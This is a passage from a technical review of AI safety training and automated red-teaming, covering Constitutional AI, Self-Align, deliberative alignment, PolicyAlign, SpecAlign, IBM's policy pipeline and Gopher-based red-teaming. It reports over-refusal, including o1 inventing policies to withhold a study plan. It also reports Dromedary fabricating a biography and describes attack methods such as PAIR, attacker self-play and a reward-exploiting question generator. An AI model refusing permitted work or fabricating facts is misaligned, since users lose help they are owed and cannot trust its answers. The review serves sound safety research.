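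A second measure avoids part of this problem. The researchers trained a model to predict how crowdworkers would rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, their success in getting an assistant to produce something harmful. They used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. During training, predicted harm fell for the Constitutional AI models and the assistant trained on human harm labels, but rose for the helpful-only assistant. Crowdworkers may use the scale differently from one another, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

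Ratings like these let people press a model on a weak answer, because they write their side of the conversation as they go. The ratings show which model people prefer under a given instruction, but not how often a model fails in ordinary use. A few thousand conversations will miss most failures that occur once in 100,000. The crowdworkers' conversations also resembled the training prompts, so the scores give little information about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

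### What the critiques and principles added

To find out whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without writing a critique first. A preference model trained on human labels then scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Critiqued revisions always scored higher, but the difference was very small in large models. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, though its revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but critiques that are so often wrong are doubtful evidence of why an answer changed.

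Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. The paper is inconsistent about whether using more principles made the answers more varied. In a figure caption, Bai and colleagues write that they found more variety and that it helped the model explore during reinforcement learning. In the main text, they write that they expected more variety but had not studied it quantitatively. Comparing revisions made with one principle and with 16, using a measure such as Self-BLEU or embedding distance, would have answered the question.

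Later work also suggests that the list need not be long. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested a constitution with a single general principle. The largest models generalised from it well enough to become harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, though the researchers concluded that specific principles still have value. *C3AI* (2025) built an effective constitution from 15 of the 58 principles then on Anthropic's list. It also found that principles about ethics and rights predicted people's preferred answers better than principles about neutrality and caution.

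One explanation is that the model supplies much of the content itself. None of Bai and colleagues' 32 principles names privacy, yet privacy is the first thing the model raised about the wifi answer. This helps when the model's idea of harm matches the developer's, but it makes a constitution less transparent than it looks. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much a list of principles leaves undecided. They had models extract principles from datasets of human preferences, then used those principles to predict which of two answers people had chosen. Predictions from a model that read the whole list matched a majority vote over the individual principles on only 73% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. Two different models that applied the same principle to the same pair also agreed 73% of the time, compared with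 81% for repeated runs of one model. So the same constitution can produce noticeably different labels when a developer changes the judge model.

Constitutional AI uses one principle at a time, so it doesn't have to combine them. If politeness favours one answer and honesty the other, the label depends on which principle the script draws, and the preference model learns something like an average. Bai and colleagues reported that drawing from all 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one throughout, but nobody decided how much weight each principle should have. They described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should redo it. If the public is asked, the answers may depend on wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may endorse "AI should be honest" more or less readily than "AI should not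 deceive users".

### Stock phrases

With too much reinforcement learning, the models became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. The preference model presumably gave warm language high scores, so the models learned to use it whether or not it suited the question.

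Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. In three of the 16 second-stage principles, for instance, they told the judge model to avoid answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. They judged the improvement by reading samples and did not report how often the phrases appeared before and after.

Repetition can also start in the first stage. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model. The first stage used about 10,000 revised answers, and the second used 5,000 preference pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on a test of general conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because answers to follow-up questions got worse. The model also sometimes ended an answer by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to first-stage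 revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that small models can't produce good enough data to improve themselves. Poor filtering is an equally good explanation, because Zhang did not retrain the model on cleaned data.

### Labels from models and from people

Bai and colleagues never directly compared human labels with model labels, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made the comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They took existing pairs of answers with human labels, had a large model label the same pairs, and trained the same small model on each set of labels. Human evaluators rated 88% of the answers as harmless after training on the model's labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either. The two kinds of label did equally well on summarisation and helpful dialogue.

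The 88% harmlessness score is surprising because the model's harmlessness labels matched the human ones only about 70% of the time. Noise in the human labels may explain it. On the summarisation data, human annotators agreed with one another only 73–77% of the time, and labels from a model that applies one standard consistently could be easier to learn from. Another possible explanation is that the trained model refused more often, which could raise its score because evaluators marked each answer only as harmless or harmful.

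Lee and colleagues also found that the judge model's choice could depend on which answer came first, especially in smaller models, so they had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. On summarisation, the largest judge model's labels matched human labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the smallest. The smallest judge's labels were still useful for training a model of the same size. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the largest judge.

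Some of the success of this kind of training in open models probably comes from access to a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that developers commonly fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. The second step improved the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most models, but fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 did as well or better without any preference labels. The criticism applies less to Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic's own models wrote and judged the answers. Sharma and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions and didn't test harmlessness.

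*HRLAIF* (2024) gives a reason for caution about comparisons of answers in general, because an answer can evidently be more appealing than its rival and still not be good enough. After training on a model's labels, the target model won more comparisons judged by human evaluators, but the share of its answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The judge model had been unreliable on certain kinds of task, and the reward model trained on its labels was poor at telling whether an answer was correct.

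### Self-Align

Constitutional AI needs a helpful assistant to start from, and Anthropic had used many human labels to train one. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, instead started from LLaMA-65B, which Meta had trained only to predict text. Their method, Self-Align, uses fewer than 300 lines of human writing, including 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. They named the resulting assistant Dromedary.

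The first of its four stages generates prompts. Standard Self-Instruct, with its usual 175 seed prompts, produced 267,597. For a second, topic-guided procedure, the researchers wrote 20 more seeds, each with a topic and a type of question that a model is likely to get wrong. One pairs the topic "Election" with questions about future events, and another pairs "Intellectual Property" with questions that need legal expertise. Given one question type at a time, LLaMA suggested ten new topics of at most three words each. After removing duplicates, the script gave LLaMA 20 combinations of topic and type as hints and asked for 20 instructions that a machine-learning model could not answer or would answer wrongly. This procedure added 99,121 prompts.

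Choosing topics first was meant to widen coverage, and it did change the prompts. Prompts from ordinary Self-Instruct mostly led LLaMA to apply the principles on reasoning and creativity, while the topic-guided ones more often called for factual knowledge or a balanced treatment of a controversy. The researchers called the procedure "red-teaming", which overstates how adversarial the seeds are. The 20 seeds cover science, art, travel, the news and personal taste, and none is a request for help with anything harmful. The closest to one is a question about what to do on seeing someone steal from a store.

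In the second stage, LLaMA answers the prompts with all 16 principles and the 5 worked examples in its context. The principles include ethics, candour about what the model doesn't know, and step-by-step explanation. Before each answer, the model writes a short note, which the researchers call internal thoughts, naming the principles that apply. In one worked example, the question is who will be US president in 2025. The assistant writes in its note that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then explains in its answer that it can't know.

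The third stage, "principle engraving", is context distillation. The researchers removed low-quality answers, deleted the principles, examples and notes, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the remaining 258,878 prompt-answer pairs. They report that the trained model beat the prompted one on alignment tests, even though the prompted model is in theory the upper limit for this kind of training. They attribute this to training directly on good answers across many prompts.

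After the third stage, Dromedary's answers were too brief, and it sometimes recited an encyclopedia passage instead of addressing the question. In the fourth stage, the researchers prompted the third-stage model with a description of an assistant that gives long, thorough answers, collected 358,777 of its responses, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them.

### Dromedary's scores and failures

The main safety test was HHH Eval, a set of questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each question has two candidate answers, and the model scores a point if it assigns the better one a higher probability.

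| Category | LLaMA-65B | Alpaca-65B | Dromedary after stage 3 | Dromedary after stage 4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Each category has only about 50 questions, so a score of 0.91 is uncertain by roughly 8 percentage points either way. Dromedary's gain in harmlessness over LLaMA is about ten questions, and its shortfall against ChatGPT is about two. Its gain in honesty is one question. The harmlessness gain over LLaMA is large enough to take seriously, but the gap with ChatGPT is too small to rank the two models. None of the five worked examples shows the model turning down a harmful request, so the improvement must have come from the wording of the principles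 and what LLaMA had already learned from its training text.

Training for longer answers lowered some scores, an effect Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". The overall score fell from 0.85 to 0.83. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 0.74 to 0.72, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.57 to 0.61. The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare models' answers to general questions. In this comparison, the final Dromedary scored higher than Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but lower than ChatGPT and Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations.

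The tax illustrates the main weakness of multiple-choice tests. They are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but they measure only whether a model can tell a better answer from a worse one when it sees both, not what it will write when a user asks the question. Here, training improved one ability while harming the other.

After training, the final Dromedary model failed on two kinds of question that its worked examples had shown how to handle. In one example, the assistant is asked about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, and admits that it lacks information about the person. When Dromedary was asked the same question, it invented a biography, including a birth year and a professorship. In another example, the assistant explains that it can't look up the weather. When Dromedary was asked about the weather in New York, it gave the city's population and land area. Sun and colleagues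 list both as prominent types of failure, and they left human evaluation to future work.

### Revising afterwards or reasoning beforehand

The two methods differ in when the model applies its principles and in how much human work lies behind them.

| | Constitutional AI | Self-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the answers | assistant already trained by RLHF to be helpful | LLaMA-65B with no assistant training |
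| When it applies principles | after a first answer, and again when comparing answers | before answering |
| Principles in the prompt | one, drawn at random | all 16 |
| Human preference labels | 135,296, all on helpfulness | none |
| Human-written prompts | 177,792 | 195 |
| Main evaluation | crowdworkers' comparisons | multiple-choice tests and ratings by GPT-4 |

Revision lets the model react to what it has written, which helps when a harmless question leads to a harmful answer. It also allows a list of any length, because the model sees one principle at a time. However, drawing principles at random wastes some revisions, since a principle about sexism is of little use on the wifi question. Self-Align lets the model choose the relevant rules, but the whole list has to fit in its context window. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, so the researchers limited answers to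 256 tokens. This limit may have contributed to the brevity that the fourth stage was meant to correct. A later version, Dromedary-2, used a model with a larger context window and better worked examples, and performed better even without the fourth stage.

Constitutional AI can fairly be described as "without human feedback" only with respect to harm. People supplied all the helpfulness labels and nearly a quarter of the red-teaming prompts used in the first stage. Self-Align comes much closer to working without human feedback, and its researchers stress that, unlike Alpaca, it doesn't rely on a model that someone else has already aligned. A small exception is the 910 examples they added from the Vicuna project to teach Dromedary its own identity.

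The published results don't show which order works better, because the two teams used different models, prompts and tests. Sun and colleagues did not add self-critique and reinforcement learning to Dromedary, leaving that experiment for later. Constitutional AI has had the larger practical influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that Anthropic has used it in its Claude models. Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution for them.

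Both lists are also very short. Dromedary's one-sentence rule on ethics is that the assistant should steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics. It includes no guidance for cases like a novelist who needs a plausible burglary or a nurse who asks about lethal doses, and a model that follows it literally could refuse both. Detailed safety policies, which run to many pages, are one attempt to settle such cases in advance.

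## Training experiments with data generated from a detailed safety policy

A detailed safety policy divides risks into categories and states what an answer in each category may and may not contain. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imagined IBM customer whose travel assistant receives questions about alcohol. Where adults may drink, the policy on minors forbids explaining how to get around age checks but permits facts about the legal drinking age and alcohol's effects on developing bodies. Where alcohol is illegal, a separate policy forbids even recommending a bar but permits suggesting non-alcoholic drinks.

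Models don't reliably follow every part of a long safety policy in their prompt, so developers use the policy to generate training data instead.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes the method that later work builds on. It is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and a set of prompts sorted into safety categories. For each prompt, it puts the policy text for that category in the system prompt, and the model reasons and answers. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards those with low scores. It then removes the policy from the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same judge model supplies the rewards.

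This is context distillation, except that the reasoning refers to the relevant rules, so the model learns what the policy contains as well as how to behave. Constitutional AI's training examples leave the principles out. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for help evading the police. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and declines.

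In the system card for o1, the first full model trained this way, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 avoided unsafe output on 92% of a difficult set of prompts, compared with 71.3% for the older GPT-4o. It also complied with 94% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o. Improving on both is harder than improving on one, because a model can avoid harm by refusing more requests. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed.

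A model that relies on recalling a policy can also recall it incorrectly. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over about 102,000 responses to generated prompts and found 91 in which the model had apparently invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, the model refused a user's request for a study plan for a university application, reasoning that this would be a kind of academic doping. The count is rough, since the monitor was only 92% accurate on a small test set.

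In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the fine-tuning stage with open models. They wrote a policy covering twelve categories, took harmful requests from a public dataset, and kept 500 examples whose reasoning and answers GPT-4o rated highly. For comparison, they trained the same models either to give a fixed refusal to every request or to reason from a short rule and a few example cases. The table gives the percentage of PAIR attacks that succeeded. In PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the target model to comply.

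| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| fixed refusals | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| reasoning from the detailed policy | 38.0 | 79.9 |
| reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5 | 78.6 |

The detailed policy helped least in both models. Fixed refusals did well against attacks but made the models refuse many harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think long lists of rules push a model to match requests against the list and so overlook harms the list doesn't name. Their test used small models, little data and no reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence about copies of the method made with few resources than about OpenAI's own results. Anthropic has also reported better results from model spec midtraining than from a baseline modelled on this fine-tuning stage.

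### Selecting the requests that a policy changes

Deliberative alignment needs a set of prompts, which may not exist yet for a new risk. In March 2026, for instance, Chinese agencies issued safety rules for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, soon after it became popular. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Alibaba, therefore generates the prompts from the policy as well.

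A strong generator, GPT-5.4, reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it, with instructions to vary the category, severity and wording. The target model then answers each request $x$ twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. Call the policy-guided answer $y_T$ and the default answer $y_S$. The script computes

$$s(x) = \bar\ell_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_T \mid x),$$

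where $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer when it can't see the policy. Suppose the default answer averages −0.4 and the policy-guided one −1.6. The score is 1.2, which means the policy changes the model's behaviour a great deal. If the policy-guided answer averaged −0.5, the score would be 0.1 and training on that request would teach the model little. The script keeps the highest-scoring requests. The score measures the size of the change and can't tell whether it is an improvement, so a garbled policy-guided answer could also rank high.

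Training uses the on-policy form of context distillation, with the policy $c$ in the teacher's prompt only. For an answer $\hat y$ that the student writes, the loss is

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, \hat y_{<t})\big).$$

This loss puts the student's distribution first, reversing the order in Anthropic's 2021 formula. It therefore mainly penalises the student for giving weight to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which suits a task where certain answers should never appear.

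Wu and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a general policy based on a risk profile from NIST, the US standards agency. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Version | Successful attacks (%, four tests) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) | General ability (%, three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 31.52 | 94.4 | 43.79 |
| policy in the prompt | 19.29 | 85.2 | 44.86 |
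| supervised fine-tuning | 8.03 | 81.6 | 38.04 |
| AlphaAlign (reinforcement learning) | 7.99 | 84.0 | 41.08 |
| NSPO (reinforcement learning) | 8.15 | 84.8 | 43.58 |
| reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward | 7.50 | 82.0 | 43.62 |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95 | 88.8 | 44.58 |

All the trained versions resist attacks about equally well. PolicyAlign's advantage is doing less damage to everything else, although its lead over NSPO on XSTest is only about ten prompts. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also changes both the training method and the source of the answers. The supervised baseline learned from GPT-5.4's answers, whereas the model trained with PolicyAlign learned from its own, so the baseline's loss of ability may come from imitating another model's writing.

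PolicyAlign also resisted attacks much better than the same model with the policy in its prompt, whose performance is in theory the upper limit for context distillation. This is probably because the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves as the student does.

Compared with selecting requests at random, using the filter reduced attack success rates from 26% to about 12% on WildJailbreak and from 28% to about 16% on Fortress, the two tests with adversarial wording. Without the filter, PolicyAlign did worse than supervised fine-tuning, which had attack success rates of 14% and 18%. Increasing the data from 500 to 1,000 requests helped more than increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000.

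The researchers also tried policies based on professional codes for medicine, law and finance. On one finance test, the average harmfulness of answers fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless finance questions, compared with 85.6% after supervised fine-tuning. These results are stronger evidence than the general tests that a model can learn something new from a policy, because the original Qwen model already refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests in those tests.

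### Searching for violations with an attacker

A generator that is just given a policy tends to write obvious violations. In *SpecAlign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for subtler ones by having models attack each other. They split OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, into single rules and label each by topic, by the stage of a conversation it governs, and by whether it encourages or forbids something. A script then samples 8 to 13 rules to form a small specification and ranks them, in case they conflict, using a scheme the researchers devised. For example, rules that forbid something outrank rules that encourage something at the same stage.

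Each attempt starts from a seed prompt written for one of the rules. A planner model chooses a strategy, an attacker writes a message, and a defender answers it. GPT-5.2 judges whether the answer breaks a rule. If the answer doesn't break a rule, the attacker tries again, up to five times. If it does, it becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the target model writes the preferred one with access to the specification. Attacker and defender then swap roles. Successful attacks go into a pool that guides later plans, but only if they differ enough from those already there.

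The team made ten specifications and generated 277 to 720 pairs for each, at about four cents a pair. The defender has to be fairly weak, because a robust one like GPT-5.2 breaks too few rules to produce much data. The team trained on the pairs and about 4,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

| Target model | Average rule compliance before | After |
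|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance rose for every model on every specification, by 0.02 to 0.23. The paper's text calls gains of up to 26.9% "absolute", but they are relative. On Llama, the full method beat two other learning algorithms trained on the same pairs and two methods that construct data through self-play or debate. Removing the multi-agent setup, the pool or the role swap lowered compliance, though every reduced version still beat the original model.

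The wider safety results are weaker. Most scores are multiples of 1/59, so those tests probably had only 59 questions each, and one answer changes a score by 1.7 percentage points. Llama gave unsafe answers to 59% of the harmful requests before training and to between 42% and 59% afterwards, depending on the specification. Training a model to follow a dozen rules about tone, accuracy and risk evidently does little to stop it from helping with harmful requests in general.

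### Harmless prompts and over-refusal

IBM's pipeline is the simplest of the three. A user supplies a policy for one risk and some seed examples. In the sample configuration, Mixtral 8x7B writes new prompts intended to break the policy, using three examples each time. A script removes duplicates, and then IBM's safety classifier, Granite Guardian, keeps only the prompts it rates as unsafe. Mixtral answers these prompts, guided by the policy's list of permitted content, and Granite Guardian keeps only the answers it rates as safe.

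Baracaldo and colleagues built the filters because of two problems. First, when they simply asked a model for "unsafe" examples, the results reflected that model's own safety training more than the policy. This matters most for rules specific to one organisation. For example, a company may not want its assistant to discuss competitors, but few models would classify a question about a competitor as unsafe. Second, open models had trouble writing malicious prompts at all for some risks, so the team had to give them more seeds.

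The other problem is that many supposedly unsafe prompts are harmless. For example, a weak generator asked for a prompt that breaks the rule against giving out private addresses might write "How do I find the address of my local library?" The next stage treats every prompt as a violation and writes a refusal. Fine-tuning on enough of these pairs teaches the model to refuse questions it should answer, which is called over-refusal. When the IBM team compared the pipeline with its earlier version, which didn't use a policy, they noticed that the new one filtered out harmless prompts that resembled malicious ones.

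Removing these prompts is sensible but probably not enough. Jin and colleagues' fixed refusals caused over-refusal even though a classifier had sorted the requests into hazard categories, and every version of Qwen2.5-7B trained in the PolicyAlign experiment answered fewer harmless requests than the original. A model that sees only violations in safety training gets no practice distinguishing them from similar but harmless requests. A pipeline could provide that practice by pairing such harmless requests with helpful answers, but IBM's discards them.

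SpecAlign mixed ordinary helpful examples from the Alpaca dataset into its training data. After training, Llama answered between 76% and 83% of the harmless requests in a test called FalseReject, up from 61%. SpecAlign doesn't report how much of this increase came from the Alpaca data alone.

Baracaldo and colleagues say they successfully trained LoRA adapters (small add-on modules) on data from the IBM pipeline, but they give no benchmark scores, baselines or ablations. Their account is a useful report of what went wrong in practice, but it is not evidence that the filters reduce over-refusal in a trained model.

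### Whether a policy is enough

According to Wu and colleagues, generating data with PolicyAlign requires "only the safety policy itself, without human annotation or existing safety datasets". That is true of the generation step, but they first rewrote each source document as direct instructions to a model, because documents such as a code of ethics for doctors aren't written for chatbots. They acknowledge that real policies may be long, ambiguous or overlapping and may need interpretation before the method can use them.

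The other pipelines need more input. SpecAlign uses seed prompts and some hand-labelling of the rules, and IBM's pipeline uses seed examples. Writing the policy also takes work. Baracaldo et al. asked six colleagues, including lawyers and security specialists, to revise 102 draft policies. The group merged duplicates and settled conflicts, which left 80. A separate group of three legal experts wrote one policy from scratch and found the format easy to use, though they copied it into Word to edit it.

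How well a policy works also depends on the model that is given it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared reasoning models of different sizes as teachers and found that larger ones gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. When Jin and colleagues put their detailed policy in the prompt of a small model, Llama-3-8B, and told it to reason about the rules, the success rate of PAIR attacks rose from 44% to 78%. For Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, the same policy lowered the rate from 84% to 56%. Distilling Llama-3-8B's policy-guided answers back into the model could therefore make it less safe.

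It is also unclear how much a policy's detail contributes. None of PolicyAlign's baselines replaces the long policy with a single sentence such as "refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones", so some of its gains might have been possible without a policy document. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and the short rule with cases performed better in both models. Detail probably matters more where the policy departs from common sense, as with IBM's two rules on alcohol, but nobody has tested this directly.

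### Who judges compliance

The pipelines depend on models at almost every step:

| Method | Writes the prompts | Writes the answers | Filters the data | Judges the trained model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | existing prompts | the target model | a reward model that sees the policy | an automatic grader |
| PolicyAlign | GPT-5.4 | the target model | the target model's own probabilities | Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o |
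| SpecAlign | GPT-4o and GLM-4.5-Air | the target model (preferred) and the defender (rejected) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Granite.Trust | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Granite Guardian | no scores reported |

If the generator never produces a certain kind of violation, filtering can't add the missing examples, a problem that methods like Data Advisor try to address. PolicyAlign has some protection against this because it was tested on prompts from external benchmarks. SpecAlign has less because its compliance tests use the same specifications as its training data, and the models that helped build them include GLM-4.5-Air, which also took part in the attacks, and GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the results.

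*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favour target models trained on data from a model related to the judge, such as the judge itself or one from the same family. In the PolicyAlign experiment, this bias would probably help the supervised baseline on XSTest, since GPT-4o judged the answers and GPT-5.4 had written the baseline's training answers. That makes PolicyAlign's lead on XSTest more credible. The attack scores come from Qwen3Guard, which belongs to the same model family as most of the target models.

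Even unrelated judges disagree about what a policy means. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), and most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. *SpecEval* (2025) found that two of its three judges slightly favoured their own output, and recommends averaging over several judges. SpecAlign's gains for Qwen3-8B average 0.04, while two judges in *SpecEval* could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and specification.

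One of SpecAlign's published examples shows how a judge's interpretation of a rule affects the training data. The attacker asks the defender to play the director of a struggling clinic, whose rich donor wants priority for a private patient. The defender recommends treating people by medical need and considering the effect on the clinic's long-term mission. The judge, GPT-5.2, rated the answer generally ethical but marked it as breaking the rule on "big-picture thinking" because it lacked an explicit long-term strategy. The pipeline counted this as a successful attack, so a reasonable answer became an example to train against.

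Wang, Huang and colleagues had people check their labels, but the check was not fully independent. Two doctoral students and, again, GPT-5.2 rated a sample of the pairs and agreed 95.6% of the time. That figure measures agreement between the raters, not the share of labels they found correct. To validate the compliance scores, the students saw the judge's verdicts and said whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely.

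In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's method uses a model to judge outputs inside its own training loop, so any mistake in the initial setup becomes entrenched and spreads. OpenAI does use the same judge to filter the examples and later supply the rewards, so a loophole it misses at the first stage can earn a high reward at the second. OpenAI compares the finished model's behaviour with human evaluations, but Mowshowitz points out that this catches only the failures people can recognise. IBM's tools pose a similar risk in deployment, because a newer version of Granite Guardian can also enforce the policy on live conversations. The lawyers who revised IBM's policies would be well placed to spot a shared misreading, but their reported work didn't cover the examples that Mixtral generated from those policies.

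## Tests of a chatbot with questions written by another model

Generated red-teaming prompts can also test a finished model. Writing such prompts by hand is slow and expensive, and people miss some of the ways a model can fail. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to post racist and sexual messages, and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write the test questions instead, which let them ask half a million.

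### The generator, the chatbot and the classifier

The generator writes a question, the chatbot answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with a handwritten prompt that made it act as a conversational assistant. The generator was Gopher without that prompt. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots.

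Using Gopher both to generate the questions and to answer them can help find problems. In one test, it generated a question asking for a specific person's email address, which the chatbot had memorised. Using the same model could also hide problems, because Gopher will seldom generate questions about subjects it seldom writes about.

The researchers looked for other harms by changing the generator's instruction and the check on the answers. They asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers and searched the replies with a simple text pattern. It found phone numbers in 3,206 replies, and some belonged to real people. The same procedure for home addresses found only one address, which was apparently invented, and the researchers concluded that the risk was low. However, the pattern only counted an address if it included a name from a list of 20,000 cities, so it would have missed many incomplete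 addresses.

### Four ways to generate questions

The plain instruction for the main test was a one-line heading for a list of questions to ask someone, with no mention of offence or harm. Gopher continued the list until the researchers had 500,000 different questions. The classifier marked the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

The other three methods build on those successes. In few-shot prompting, a script puts five earlier questions in the generator's prompt, favouring those that drew the most offensive replies. Supervised fine-tuning trains the generator on the successful questions, with only one pass over the data to preserve variety. Reinforcement learning continues from the fine-tuned generator, which writes new questions and receives a reward for each reply. If $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, the reward is

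$$R = -\log(1-r).$$

A reply that the classifier considers 50% likely to be offensive earns about 0.7, and one at 99% earns about 4.6.

Training on this reward alone could reduce the generator to a single question that always works. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and minimised

$$L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{RL}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift and $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ falls as the expected reward rises. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

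| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Unique three-word sequences (%) | Questions that are themselves offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain instruction | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 | 2.3 |
| few-shot prompting | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 | 9.0 |
| reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 13.5 |
| reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
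| reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| people | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 | 35.6 |

### Success rate and diversity

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but made the questions far more repetitive. At 0.3, 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often misbehaved when asked to imagine being invisible, and the generator could receive the full reward again by slightly rewording the same question, so the reward did not push it toward other kinds of failure.

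The success rate can therefore be a poor guide to how many different weaknesses a test has found. Out of 1,000 questions, the most successful generator would draw about 420 offensive replies, and the plain instruction about 37. But correcting the chatbot's answers about invisibility might eliminate most of the 420 and hardly any of the 37. A high success rate is more useful for estimating how the chatbot would respond to a determined user who has found a weakness.

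A higher success rate doesn't always reduce diversity. Using a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher as the generator, Perez and colleagues increasingly favoured previously successful questions as few-shot examples. The success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU hardly changed (33.1 to 33.7). However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, so the test shifted from ordinary conversation towards provocation.

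### Questions from people

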